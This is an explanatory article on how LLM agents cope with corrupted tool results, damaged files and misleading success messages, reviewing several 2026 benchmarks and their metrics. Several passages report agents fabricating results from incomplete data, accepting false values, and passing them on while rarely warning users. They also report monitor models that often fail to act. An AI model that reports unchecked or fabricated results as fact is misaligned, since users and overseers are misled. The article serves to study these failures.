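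With clean inputs, the relationship seems to reverse. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, agents were right 90.2% of the time when their tool sequences varied little between runs, and 61.2% when they varied more. The study recommends finding unreliable runs by comparing an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run. That might work for tasks that confuse the agent, but it wouldn't detect an error when the agent follows its usual steps on a table with a swapped column.

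The most common change in steps was rerouting, in which the system chose different agents or tools or used them in a different order. It occurred in 80.6% of the runs with changed steps. Of these runs, 37.4% ran longer than the clean run and 25.3% stopped early. Some runs showed more than one pattern.

### Cost and recovery

Silent failures cost about as much as clean runs, since the system did the same work with the wrong information.

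| Result | Median token overhead |
|---|---|
| Nearly the same steps, different answer | 1.0 |
| Different steps, same answer | 1.5 (middle half: 1.1 to 2.5) |
| Both different, stopped early | 0.71 |
| Both different, ran longer | 2.1 |

A median shows the typical run, but a few runs that loop for a long time can account for most of the cost. To budget for faults, it also helps to divide the total tokens in all perturbed runs by the total in all clean runs.

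Mazhar and colleagues list the five operators with the highest median overhead for GPT-5-mini. Recovery again means matching the clean run's outcome.

| Operator | Median token overhead | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding error | 2.4 | 23.3% |
| Watermark | 2.1 | 7.0% |
| Redacted text | 1.9 | 17.8% |
| Reduced contrast | 1.8 | 9.3% |
| OCR noise | 1.4 | 21.7% |

The two image operators had the lowest recovery rates, although the system used about twice as many tokens as usual on them. Retrying may help less with an image than with text, because every attempt starts from the same damaged picture.

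These recovery rates are hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. In 48.6% of GPT-5-mini's runs, the steps changed and the answer stayed the same, so its overall recovery rate should be at least that high. However, the five percentages in the table are possible only with at least 184 runs in total. A rate of 7.0%, for example, requires at least 43 runs, three of which recover. If GPT-5-mini accounted for a third of the 614 pairs, or about 205, that would leave at most about 21 runs for the other operators. Even if the agent recovered in all of those, its overall rate would be only about 23%.

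One possible explanation is that the table counts answers that match GAIA's answer key, despite its stated definition. That would fit two nearby figures in the paper. Only 16.3% of runs with an overhead above 2 gave correct answers, and only 23.8% of those with an overhead below 1.2 did. If the table does count this way, many of the runs that matched the clean answer repeated a wrong one. Until the researchers clarify this, the rates are safer for comparing the five operators than for estimating how often the system recovers.

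### File types and models

Rerouting was the most common pattern for every type of file. Damaged tables were the most likely to make runs longer, doing so in 24.4% of cases. Damaged audio more often ended the run early, because the audio agent stopped when it couldn't transcribe the recording.

Audio faults also changed the steps early and at a consistent point, while the timing for document faults varied widely. Removing a section of a document tended to cause the earliest change. An agent can extract a wrong number without trouble, and the error can affect the steps only when the agent compares the number with something else. The average distance for an operator can hide such variation. OCR noise changed the steps by a similar amount each time, but blur had little effect on some runs and a large effect on others, probably because the needed detail was still legible in some images.

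GPT-5-mini's steps diverged from those of its clean run but led to the same answer in 48.6% of its runs, compared with 38.3% for Qwen3-235B and 35.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's steps also diverged earliest, and Mazhar and colleagues suggest that Llama may detect faults faster but be less robust to them. The order could also reflect how consistent each model's answers are without a fault, since a model whose answers often vary between clean runs will match its clean answer less often after any perturbation.

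### Why checks on errors, retries and cost miss silent failures

The software around an agent usually monitors for signs of trouble, such as the failed tool calls, excessive retries, low confidence scores and high costs listed by Mazhar and colleagues. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a plugin for Google's agent software that retries a failed tool up to three times, and OpenAI's software, which turns a tool error into a message to the model. Both respond only when a call fails, so neither responds when a parser returns a table with swapped labels without reporting an error.

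Limits on retries and cost also miss silent failures, which involve no retries and cost the usual amount. They can also stop runs that would have recovered. A limit of 1.5 times the normal token count would stop about half of the detours that ended at the clean run's answer, because the median such detour used 1.5 times the normal tokens.

Mazhar and colleagues infer this from the kinds of run they saw, and they didn't test any guardrails. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested one in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases, and added a monitor, a second model that reviewed the agent's work once an error had appeared. One of their faults returned only part of the data without an error message. In one run, the agent added up half the rows of a table and reported revenue of $32,000 when the correct answer was $48,750. With this fault,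 the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 runs. In about 100 of the matching runs without a monitor, the fault never occurred or changed nothing, so not all of the 224 runs needed help. The monitor probably missed incomplete data in the others, which number well over 100.

Their results on retries support the same conclusion. When faults persisted, agents that retried a failing call three or more times gave a false answer in 7.0% of runs and mostly reported failure, while agents that retried at most once gave a false answer in 20.7%. A retry limit therefore mainly stops agents that have already detected a problem.

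In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), the number of steps a fault added to a run didn't indicate whether the fault was visible or hidden. A timeout, which produces an error message, added an average of 0.53 steps, and a plausible wrong value added 0.56. Removing a tool or renaming a parameter added more, 1.47 and 1.85 steps respectively, probably because the agent had to change its plan.

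Explicit errors may also be easier for agents to handle. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made tool calls fail at random in GAIA tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of the accuracy they had without these failures.

### When "recovery" means repeating a mistake

In Mazhar and colleagues' study, a matching answer can be a repeated mistake, and a changed answer isn't always a worse one.

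| Clean answer | Perturbed answer | How the study counts it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same | Recovered | The agent coped |
| Right | Wrong | Corrupted | The fault or chance did harm |
| Wrong | The same | Recovered | The agent made the same mistake twice |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | Corrupted | The agent had no right answer to lose |
| Wrong | Right | Corrupted | The answer improved |

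The last three rows could be common, because agents often fail GAIA tasks even with clean inputs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), one agent built on GPT-5, a larger model than GPT-5-mini, got 62.8% of the public questions right. Mazhar and colleagues don't report their system's accuracy on clean inputs, so readers can't work out how many runs fall into each row.

Marking both runs against the answer key solves this problem. Kaynar and colleagues also separate false answers from honest failures, in which the agent reports that the data is unavailable or gives no result. Of 2,100 runs with faults, 45.6% ended in a correct answer, 17.3% in a false answer and 37.1% in an honest failure. In Mazhar and colleagues' scheme, a false total and a message that the file is unreadable would both count as a changed answer.

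Kaynar and colleagues also found that models judge answers more consistently than behaviour. Two language models sorted 216 runs into types such as retry loops and drifting off the task, and agreed on 67% of them. They agreed on 94% when they checked the final answers from the same runs against the answer key. Calculating distance from logged events does not require a judge of behaviour.

### How much of the change is noise?

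When Mazhar and colleagues repeated the clean runs of 20 tasks five times, the median distance between repeats was 0 and the mean was about 0.05, so most of the large changes in steps probably come from the faults. But the researchers report this check only for steps and don't say how often the answer changed between clean runs, which matters most for the 15.3%. Even without a watermark, a model that reads the same image twice can take the same steps and list different fractions.

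Rabanser and colleagues tested other agents by running GAIA's public questions five times with each of 15 models, at temperature 0 where they could set it. Their consistency scores imply that two clean runs of the same task disagreed on success or failure 10% to 26% of the time, depending on the agent. The answers must have differed at least that often, since two wrong answers can also differ from each other. These agents' steps also varied more than those of Mazhar and colleagues' more rigid system, with an average distance between clean runs of 0.21 to 0.47. That system may give steadier answers too, but only comparing its answers across repeated clean runs could show this. Its temperature setting of 0 isn't enough evidence, because reasoning models such as GPT-5-mini generally don't let users set the temperature, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

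Kraishan shows how much this baseline can matter. That study also scores recovery against the same model's clean run, but compares the final state of files, bookings and other records instead of the answer. Two clean runs matched only 63.3% of the time. After a fault that returned a wrong value, the match rate was 60.4%, only slightly below that baseline. Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. The models ran at temperature 1, which probably made the baseline noisier than it would be in Mazhar and colleagues' system.

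Token overhead also varies between clean runs. Rabanser and colleagues' scores for cost, time and similar resources imply that the standard deviation between clean runs of a task averaged 26% to 62% of the mean. If token use has a standard deviation of 40% of the mean and roughly follows a lognormal distribution, about a quarter of clean pairs would show an overhead above 1.4. An overhead of 1.4 in a single run is therefore weak evidence of a detour, while a median of 1.4 over many pairs is much stronger evidence.

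Early divergence between runs isn't a reliable sign of a fault either. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, 60% of first divergences between clean runs came in the first two steps, although many of those tasks took only two or three steps. Bjarnason and colleagues studied coding agents, whose runs were much longer, and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

### Other limits of the study

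The 614 pairs come from only 32 tasks, or about 19 pairs per task. With the correlation of 0.3 used earlier for repeated tasks, they would be equivalent to about 95 independent pairs, and the 95% interval around the 15.3% would be roughly 8% to 23%.

The paper is also unclear about which faults the researchers used. For tables, its list of operators includes repeated rows and irrelevant columns, while its table of descriptions has numeric noise and wrong cell references instead. For documents, the list includes encoding errors and OCR noise, while the descriptions have false snippets and wrong page references instead. The paper also gives no error rate for the OCR noise or width for the blur. Anyone repeating the study would need to get these details from its code.

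Hugging Face no longer accepts results for the public questions on its *GAIA Leaderboard*, which it calls "no longer informative". On the private questions, the top system scored 93.36% in June 2026. Mazhar and colleagues used public questions, whose answers have been available since 2023, and their system could search the web. An agent that remembers a published answer or finds it online will seem to recover from any fault.

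The three models are no longer among the strongest, and newer ones may notice more faults or repair them more efficiently. Mazhar and colleagues also warn that the exact rates depend on their set-up, because coordinating or checking the agents differently could correct an error or spread it. They expect their main finding, that steps and answers can change independently, to hold more widely. That seems likely, since all three models showed it and a swapped column doesn't force an agent to change its steps. The 15.3% figure is much less likely to apply to another system.

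### Reading distance, cost and correctness together

Correctness should come first, with both runs marked against an answer key that accounts for the fault. Distance and cost then help explain the result.

| Steps | Cost | Perturbed answer | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Right | The fault did no harm | Whether the agent used the damaged part |
| Same | Same | Wrong | Silent failure | The values passed between steps |
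| More | Higher | Right | Recovery with extra work | Whether the extra steps dealt with the fault |
| More | Higher | Wrong | A failed attempt at repair | The first divergence and what followed |
| Fewer | Lower | None | The agent gave up or crashed | The final message |
| Fewer | Lower | Right | A shortcut, a guess or a remembered answer | Where the answer came from |

An agent's steps count as the same if they differ from its clean runs on that task no more than those clean runs differ from each other. A distance of 0.56 between a clean run and a perturbed run would be remarkable for a system whose clean runs differ by 0.05 on average, but not for one whose clean runs differ by 0.47. With five clean and five perturbed runs of a task, a researcher can compare the average distance between the two groups with the average distance within each group. If these averages are about the same, there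 is no sign that the fault changed the steps.

Token use and correctness can also be combined in one figure, the number of tokens per right answer. Suppose an agent uses 10,000 tokens per task and gets 80 of 100 tasks right with clean inputs, which is 12,500 tokens per right answer. With a fault, it uses 15,000 tokens per task and gets 70 right, or about 21,400 per right answer. The token overhead is 1.5, but the agent uses 1.7 times as many tokens per right answer. This figure doesn't include the cost of acting on the 30 wrong answers, which could easily be larger than the cost of the tokens. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that says it can't read the table from one that reports a false total, so the number of false answers should be reported with it.

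## Judging whether the agent could have caught the fault

A wrong answer after a fault doesn't always mean the agent was careless, because it may have had no way to detect the fault. For example, if the three-division revenue table comes from a scanned page and the OCR program reads West's 27 as 21, the agent may be unable to tell that the number is wrong.

| Division | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
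| North | 40 | 50 |
| South | 80 | 92 |
| West | 20 | 21 |
| Total | 140 | 169 |

West now seems to have grown by 5%, so an agent that trusts the table will answer North, at 25%. An agent that checks the total can tell that something is wrong, because the divisions' 2025 figures add up to 163, not 169. But it can't tell which figure is wrong, because a single misread digit could also have turned a 56 into North's 50, a 98 into South's 92, or a total of 163 into 169. If North's figure is the wrong one, North grew by 40% and is still the right answer. The best reply from this table alone is that the figures don't add up and the answer depends on which one is wrong.

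Without the total row, nothing contradicts the 21, so "North" is a reasonable answer, and counting it as a failure to notice the fault would be unfair.

If the agent can reopen the scan, it can find the 27 and answer West, but only if it looks. As with the misread bonus threshold, both the right answer and what we can conclude from a wrong one depend on what the agent can access.

### What counts as contrary evidence

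In October 2026, He and colleagues published SSCBench, a benchmark that addresses how to judge whether an agent could have caught a fault. It alters tool records and "success" messages in a simulated shop and airline. Most of its definitions also apply to a misread scan, but its failure rates don't, because it doesn't test altered documents or images.

Each test case has a "fault contract" that sets out the affected fact, the false claim about it, the evidence that would contradict the claim, and how the agent could get that evidence. This evidence, which He and colleagues call counterevidence, has to meet five conditions. The examples in the last column are for the revenue table.

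| Condition | Requirement | Evidence that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative as the damaged one | A blog post that puts West's revenue at 27 |
| Entity | It concerns the same thing | A figure of 27 for another company's West division |
| Scope | It concerns the same period, state or request | A forecast of 27 made in 2024 |
| Independence | The fault hasn't changed it to match | A total recalculated from the damaged cells |
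| Sufficiency | It is enough, with what the agent has been told, to contradict the false claim | A total that may include divisions not in the table |

An operator can accidentally erase the evidence of a fault when changing a cell in a spreadsheet. Spreadsheet totals are usually formulas, so if the software recalculates, the total becomes 163 and agrees with the changed cell. In a CSV file, the total stays at 169 and the mismatch remains.

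The total row only partly meets the sufficiency condition. It doesn't match the sum of the four figures, but the mismatch doesn't show which figure is wrong. It can therefore support a claim that the agent should have noticed a problem, but not that it should have known West's 21 was wrong.

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) altered single figures in the financial statements of 43 large US companies and asked models whether the statements were consistent. In 119 of the altered versions, the part shown to the model didn't include the changed figure, so Panda relabelled them "not enough information" and left them out of the detection scores. Nine of the 14 model runs also flagged 95% to 100% of the unaltered statements. GPT-4.1, for example, misused a total when it added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion.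 The simplified statement had left out the other current assets. The prompt may have encouraged such mistakes by giving the models a list of simplified subtotals to check.

A model that flags every table will seem to have caught the misread 27, so a test must also measure false alarms on the undamaged table. The damaged figure also shouldn't stand out by its format. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest of the statement, Claude Sonnet 4's detection rate fell from 100% to 79%.

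### When the evidence arrives

He and colleagues mark four points in each trace:

- **T_F**: the fault reaches the agent.
- **T_E**: the agent has received all the evidence needed to contradict it.
- **T_S**: the agent first uses the affected fact in a message, tool call or hand-over, whether correctly or not.
- **T_U**: the agent first treats the false claim as true.

A run with a T_U counts as accepting the fault. Using a doubtful value only to check it doesn't count as acceptance.

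SSCBench includes a case only if the researchers can show that T_E < T_S is possible. They record at least one sequence of permitted steps in which the agent would see the evidence before using the fact. In an actual run, the agent may see the evidence before it first uses the fact, afterwards or never.

The total row is in the same table as the fault, so the agent receives both together, but it sees the evidence in the scan only when it opens the scan. Suppose the agent receives the table at step 2, calculates the growth rates at step 3, opens the scan at step 5 and answers West at step 6. The run counts as accepting the fault, even though the final answer is right, because the agent calculated the growth rates before it saw the evidence.

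That standard seems too strict for a calculation, which takes almost no effort to redo. It makes more sense for an airline agent that has already told a customer something false. A researcher testing agents on documents could reasonably count only the final answer, or an action that is hard to undo, as using the faulty data.

### What SSCBench found

The benchmark has 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults. He and colleagues ran five agent configurations, each with a different model from DeepSeek, OpenAI or Anthropic, for a total of 1,191 runs. The main results come from the first run of each case.

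| Fault | Evidence against it | Evidence before / after / never | Accepted the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight moved to an earlier date | The outbound flight in the same record | 149 / 0 / 0 | 149 of 149 |
| Payment type switched | The payment identifier in the same record | 150 / 0 / 0 | 89 of 150 |
| Option on an ordered item changed | The shop's product record | 40 / 49 / 2 | 47 of 58 |
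| Flight change not saved, but reported as a success | The unchanged booking | 57 / 27 / 57 | 101 of 141 |

The 58 runs in the third row exclude control cases and runs that the researchers couldn't classify.

The agent accepted a false "success" message in 101 runs. It saw the unchanged booking before using the message in 17 of these runs, saw it afterwards in 27 and never saw it in 57. Only the 17 support a claim that the agent went ahead despite contrary evidence. Across all runs, the agent saw the booking first in 57 (a separate group from the 57 above) and accepted the message in 30% of them. It accepted the message in every run in which it saw the booking afterwards or not at all.

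DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted the message in all 30 of its runs without rechecking the booking, so its score doesn't measure how it handles contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the booking first in all 29 of its runs and accepted the message once. At least 13 of the 17 acceptances after contrary evidence must have come from DeepSeek's Flash model, because the other models could account for at most four.

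DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have checked that the change was saved, but didn't. Whether the agent should have is less clear, because the tool's documentation said that a success message meant it had been. Checking seems worthwhile for a flight, but an agent that checked every action reported as successful would be slow and expensive.

Accepting the false return dates is a stronger sign of carelessness. All 149 runs did so, even though the outbound date was in the same record and a return flight can't leave before the outbound one. The total row is similar, because the agent receives the evidence along with the fault but has to make a comparison that nobody asked for. However, a fault that every model accepts can't distinguish careful models from careless ones, so a test also needs easier contradictions.

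Acceptance also depends on the interface. In a matched comparison of 115 runs, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted the agent to reread the booking. The number of runs in which the agent reread it fell from 61 to 18, and in all 18 it did so only after using the message. Acceptance rose from 76 runs to all 115, with the same models and faults. For a scanned report, a note in the parser's output that the original page is available could similarly prompt the agent to check it, so researchers should keep the note's exact wording.

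Another comparison made the evidence agree with the false claim. Acceptance of the "success" message then rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56. The same control would work well for the revenue table. A researcher could keep the 21 but change the total to 163 so that it matches. If the agent answers North as often with a total of 169 as with 163, it probably isn't using the total.

Late evidence still helped. In 26 of the 27 cases where the evidence came late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false message by the end of the run. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent saw the evidence first, it still endorsed the message at the end. These figures cover only the agent's last statement, not whether it undid any harm.

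### Announced errors and corrupted results

Kraishan separately measured whether agents notice a fault and whether they recover from it. The study, also from October 2026, tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, for 1,920 runs in total. Each faulty run was meant to have one fault, but two of the faults occurred only if the agent called a particular tool.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Runs in which it occurred | Noticed | Recovered |
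|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error message | 99% | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | A message that the tool is unavailable | 71% | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | A message rejecting the call | 74% | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted result | A plausible wrong value | 97% | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| None | The normal result | – | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Overall, agents noticed 91.3% of announced errors and 58.8% of corrupted results. They also reported a problem after 26.8% of successful calls (last row), so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms too. A language model judged from the agent's next message whether it had noticed, so an agent that became suspicious but didn't say so would count as not noticing.

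Kraishan corrupted results by changing a number by 20% to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. Agents missed 41% of the corrupted results. Some of the changes created a visible contradiction, such as a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity. Others may have contradicted nothing, and Kraishan's findings don't separate the two, so the 41% doesn't measure carelessness. Applying the five conditions to each corrupted value would show how many of the misses were avoidable.

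The recovery rate for corrupted results can also overstate how often agents recover, because Kraishan checks only whether the stored records match those from a clean run. If an agent reads a wrong price and passes it on to the user, the records don't change, so the run can still count as recovered.

A change of plan isn't good evidence that an agent has noticed a fault. Models with a reasoning mode noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered at about the same rate.

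### When the agent already knows the answer

Researchers can also test whether an agent could have caught a fault by asking it the same question without the tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models and three tools. The last column covers only the questions that a model got right in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

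| Tool | False result | Accepted | Accepted despite knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model that summarises documents | One main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs code | Numbers wrong by a factor of up to 2, half with the sign reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" when given altered search results. A model's memory wouldn't count as counterevidence in SSCBench, which requires evidence from an authoritative source in the task. Trusting a search over memory is also often sensible, because facts change. The arithmetic results are harder to excuse, since the right answer to a sum doesn't change and the models had shown they could work it out.

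Across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that accepted a false search or code result warned the user. Yet two Qwen3 models usually noticed a conflict when they accepted a wrong number from the code tool. Their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs and the correct value in 73% and 64%. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model rarely questioned altered inputs in the 30 failed runs they examined.

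However, the code tool's errors were unusually hard to catch. It altered every number it printed, so running the calculation again gave no independent check and could seem to confirm the error. The source of the result also mattered. Six models accepted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when they came from the tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output, although the two set-ups differed in other ways too.

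Telling agents to check tool results had mixed effects. Kraishan told two models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected, but this hardly changed how often they detected corrupted ones. Yang and colleagues told agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, which lowered acceptance from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search.

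### When the agent could have reopened the scan

An agent that gives a wrong answer without opening the scan has made a different mistake from one that opens the scan and still answers wrongly. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, separate these cases for agents that search a collection of texts. The agents first see short extracts and can then open the full passages. When an agent answered without opening any passage, Roh and Han reran the question and made it open at least one before answering. Accuracy on these questions rose by 14.9 to 19.9 percentage points on three benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, it rose from 22.5% to 37.4%, so failing to open a passage explained only some of the errors.

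The same method would work for the scan. A researcher can repeat the failed runs, requiring the agent to open the page before answering. If it now answers West, it probably failed mainly because it hadn't opened the page. If it still answers North, it either misread the scan or trusted the OCR text more.

The source a model relies on can depend on the task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave six small vision-language models an image and a text that supported different answers, then made one of the two harder to read. In 229 conflicts between a chart and a report, all six models shifted their preference more when the chart was degraded than when the text was. With maths problems, five of the six shifted more when the text was degraded. An agent that opens a blurred scan may therefore still rely on clean but wrong OCR text.

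Opening a source doesn't guarantee that the agent gets the evidence. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave three agents tasks that each required one action, such as a refund, but withheld a record needed to justify it. The agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs in which they acted, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record. A log that lists only tool calls would not show that the record was missing.

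### Can another model find the error?

Working out these timings by hand is slow, so He and colleagues tested whether automatic judges could do it. They used 120 runs with faults and 40 clean runs, and human reviewers provided the reference labels for the faulty runs.

| Judge | Accepting runs found | First error located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the trace, tool descriptions and rules | 56% | 34% |
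| The same, with the fault contract | 83% | 49% |
| AgentRx, an existing diagnosis tool, adapted to the task | 82% | 51% |

The best judges could usually tell that an agent had accepted a fault, but they found the exact step only about half the time, which isn't accurate enough to decide whether the evidence came before that step. The task itself seems reasonably well defined, since three human reviewers working independently chose the same step in 84 of the 86 runs where all three located one.

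The judges also tended to treat a fault as accepted just because it was present. The language model with the fault contract gave a verdict on 20 runs in which the agent had not accepted the fault, and wrongly marked 16 as acceptances. AgentRx found 93% of acceptances when evidence of the fault had appeared before first use, but only 9% when no evidence had appeared. Relying on AgentRx would therefore overstate how often agents ignore evidence, because it misses most of the acceptances where there was none.

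The benchmark's own procedure did much better. It lists every later use of the affected value, then applies the fault contract to each one. The step it identified matched the human reference in 75 of the 79 runs where both located the first error. The procedure was designed for these four faults, so a researcher who adapts it to tables or scans should check a sample by hand.

### What to record before saying that an agent ignored evidence

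The claim needs a run in which valid evidence reached the agent before it used the false value, and the agent treated that value as true anyway. Even then, as Lin and colleagues point out, a trace shows what information was available, not what the model relied on internally. For each fault, the record should include:

- **The evidence.** Write down what contradicts the false value and check it against the five conditions. For a total row, confirm that the table is complete and that the total didn't change with the cell.
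- **What the evidence proves.** It may identify the wrong value or only show that something is wrong. The answer key should match.
- **The order of events.** Log the steps at which the fault arrived, the last necessary piece of evidence arrived and the agent first used the value, and state what counts as use.
- **What each lookup returned.** For a scan, save the image at the size the model received, since the 27 may have been illegible.
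- **Any cues.** Keep the prompts, tool descriptions and messages that told the agent it could check.
- **Two controls.** Run the clean input to count false alarms, and run the fault with the evidence removed or changed to agree with it.
- **The number of runs in each group.** Report acceptance separately for evidence that came before use, after use and never. If the first group is empty, the test hasn't shown whether the agent ignores evidence.

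## Using the results to choose and repair an agent

A perturbation test scores each agent on clean inputs (C) and on perturbed inputs (P). Studies usually report the absolute drop, C − P, or the relative drop, (C − P) / C. Either can mislead when reported without the clean score. The table shows some results from *AgentPerturb*, in which Xu and colleagues used two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon has tasks involving several software applications.

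| Model and benchmark | Clean | Perturbed | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Toolathlon | 32.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 points | 24.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High, Toolathlon | 16.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 points | 48.1% |
| Kimi-K3, APEX-Agents | 40.0 | 39.0 | 1.0 point | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, APEX-Agents | 88.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 points | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, APEX-Agents | 85.5 | 80.6 | 4.9 points | 5.7% |

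DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Hunyuan-3-High lost almost the same number of points on Toolathlon, but the loss was a quarter of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's clean score and nearly half of Hunyuan-3-High's. Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative drop of the ten models on APEX-Agents, but it still scored lower on the perturbed tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started much higher and lost almost half its score.

A firm that knows roughly what share of its tasks have damaged inputs, f, can combine the two scores:

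expected score = (1 − f)C + fP

DeepSeek-V4-Flash beats GPT-5.6-Sol on clean APEX-Agents tasks, but GPT-5.6-Sol is the better choice if more than about 7% of the firm's tasks have damaged inputs. If f is the share of tasks with damaged inputs, the two expected scores are equal when 88.0 − 41.0f = 85.5 − 4.9f, which gives f ≈ 6.9%. This assumes that the firm's errors do about as much harm as the test's. The 2.5-point lead on clean tasks could also be chance, since it comes from only 25 tasks.

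### AgentPerturb's twelve kinds of change

Xu and colleagues published *AgentPerturb* in October 2026. They change one of four inputs by removing something, adding something irrelevant or making something incorrect, and illustrate the 12 resulting combinations with a programming task.

| Input | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | How long to keep temporary data | An earlier request about something else | The wrong branch of the code |
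| Procedure | A required approval | An obsolete review process beside the current one | "Merge before test" |
| Earlier context | The error log | Discussion of another project | A setting attributed to the wrong module |
| Tool description | A required argument | The same tool under several names | "search-code" for a tool called "search_code" |

A language model picks a suitable input and type of change for each task, and a model then writes the edit, using examples as a guide. A separate model rejects any edit that changes a second input, alters the goal, makes the answer impossible to reach or stops the task from running. Rejected edits go back for another attempt.

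None of the edits damages a table, scan or image. The instructions for writing them also forbid changing the value of a number, date or amount, which rules out errors such as misreading an invoice total of 1,850 as 1,350.

The ten models' average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which gives the relative drops of 21.8% and 26.4% mentioned earlier. Models with high clean scores influence these figures more. Averaging each model's relative drop on Toolathlon instead gives 29.9%.

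All ten models did worse on both benchmarks, which is good evidence that the changes do harm, but the drop for any one model is much less certain. Each model attempted each clean task only once, and one Toolathlon task is worth 4 points. Hunyuan-3-High solved four clean tasks, for a score of 16.0. If it had failed one of them, its relative drop would have been 31% instead of 48%. The 25 Toolathlon tasks also may not be typical of the benchmark's 79, because Xu and colleagues used the ones for which every run finished within their computing budget.

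The most harmful change depended on the benchmark. For the five models with detailed results, changes to procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, and redundant information did more harm than missing or incorrect information. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other change. A firm whose agents mostly follow written policies may therefore need different repairs from one whose agents mostly follow short requests.

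General capability only weakly predicted robustness, and a model's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on the other. Upgrading to a newer model doesn't reliably help. GLM-5.2 had a smaller relative drop than GLM-5.1 on APEX-Agents (27.4% against 40.5%) but a much larger one on Toolathlon (55.6% against 22.1%).

Xu and colleagues examined token use for Hunyuan-3-High only. Perturbations raised the mean number of tokens per successful run by 73% but hardly changed the median, because the increase came from a few runs that went round in loops. For example, if nine runs use 100,000 tokens each and the tenth uses 830,000, the median is still 100,000 but the mean is 173,000. Successes per million tokens fell by 44%.

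The smallest edits to Hunyuan's tools seemed to do the most harm. The model lost a net four tasks in the 19 tests where the researchers gave a tool a false description, compared with one in the 19 tests where they removed a tool. These numbers are tiny, but the pattern makes sense because a tool with a false description still runs without an error message.

Xu and colleagues checked whether agents notice such problems by reading 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the clean task but failed the perturbed one. In 27 of them, the model's output never mentioned a possible problem. Two runs included a passing doubt, and one included a clear statement of a problem, after which the model gave up without asking the user. In 13 of the 30 runs, the first visible mistake was accepting a corrupted value and carrying it forward.

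The audit explains only part of this model's losses. The model scored 41 points lower on APEX-Agents over 300 perturbed runs, equivalent to losing 123 tasks, but only ten of the audited runs come from that benchmark. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, so much of the drop may come from answers that got worse without failing completely. The audit also left out successful runs, in which the model may have detected more of the perturbations.

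### Why fault scores can be near 1.00

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with noise added to users' messages or to tool results, and found an average relative drop of about 21%. This noise is closer to a damaged file than most of AgentPerturb's edits are. On customer-service tasks, the models' average score works out at 0.64 with clean inputs, 0.56 with noisy messages and 0.42 with noisy tool results. Models with reasoning switched on were mostly no more robust than the others.

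These drops probably overstate the effect of ordinary errors because the test is partly an attack. Wang and colleagues used feedback from a strong reference model to repeatedly adjust the instructions for generating noise, so that the noise would harm that model's performance as much as possible while leaving the task solvable.

*ReliabilityBench* found a smaller effect from rewording and complicating the user's request. The success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, which Gupta calls an 8.8% decline. The drop is 8.8 percentage points, or about 9% in relative terms. These figures are close only because the starting rate was nearly 100%. The test had only 20 tasks.

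The scores from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) look much better. HAL's fault score is an agent's accuracy with faults divided by its accuracy without them, capped at 1. On Princeton's GAIA page, ten of the 15 agents score 1.00. One of the ten gets 12.9% of the questions right, so a very weak agent can get a perfect fault score.

These scores are high mainly because HAL injects few faults. Rabanser and colleagues set the software to select 20% of tool calls for a fault. According to their pseudocode, the software then makes up to three attempts to run each selected call normally, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent receives a fault in only 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2.1%, of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls has about a 19% chance of receiving at least one fault.

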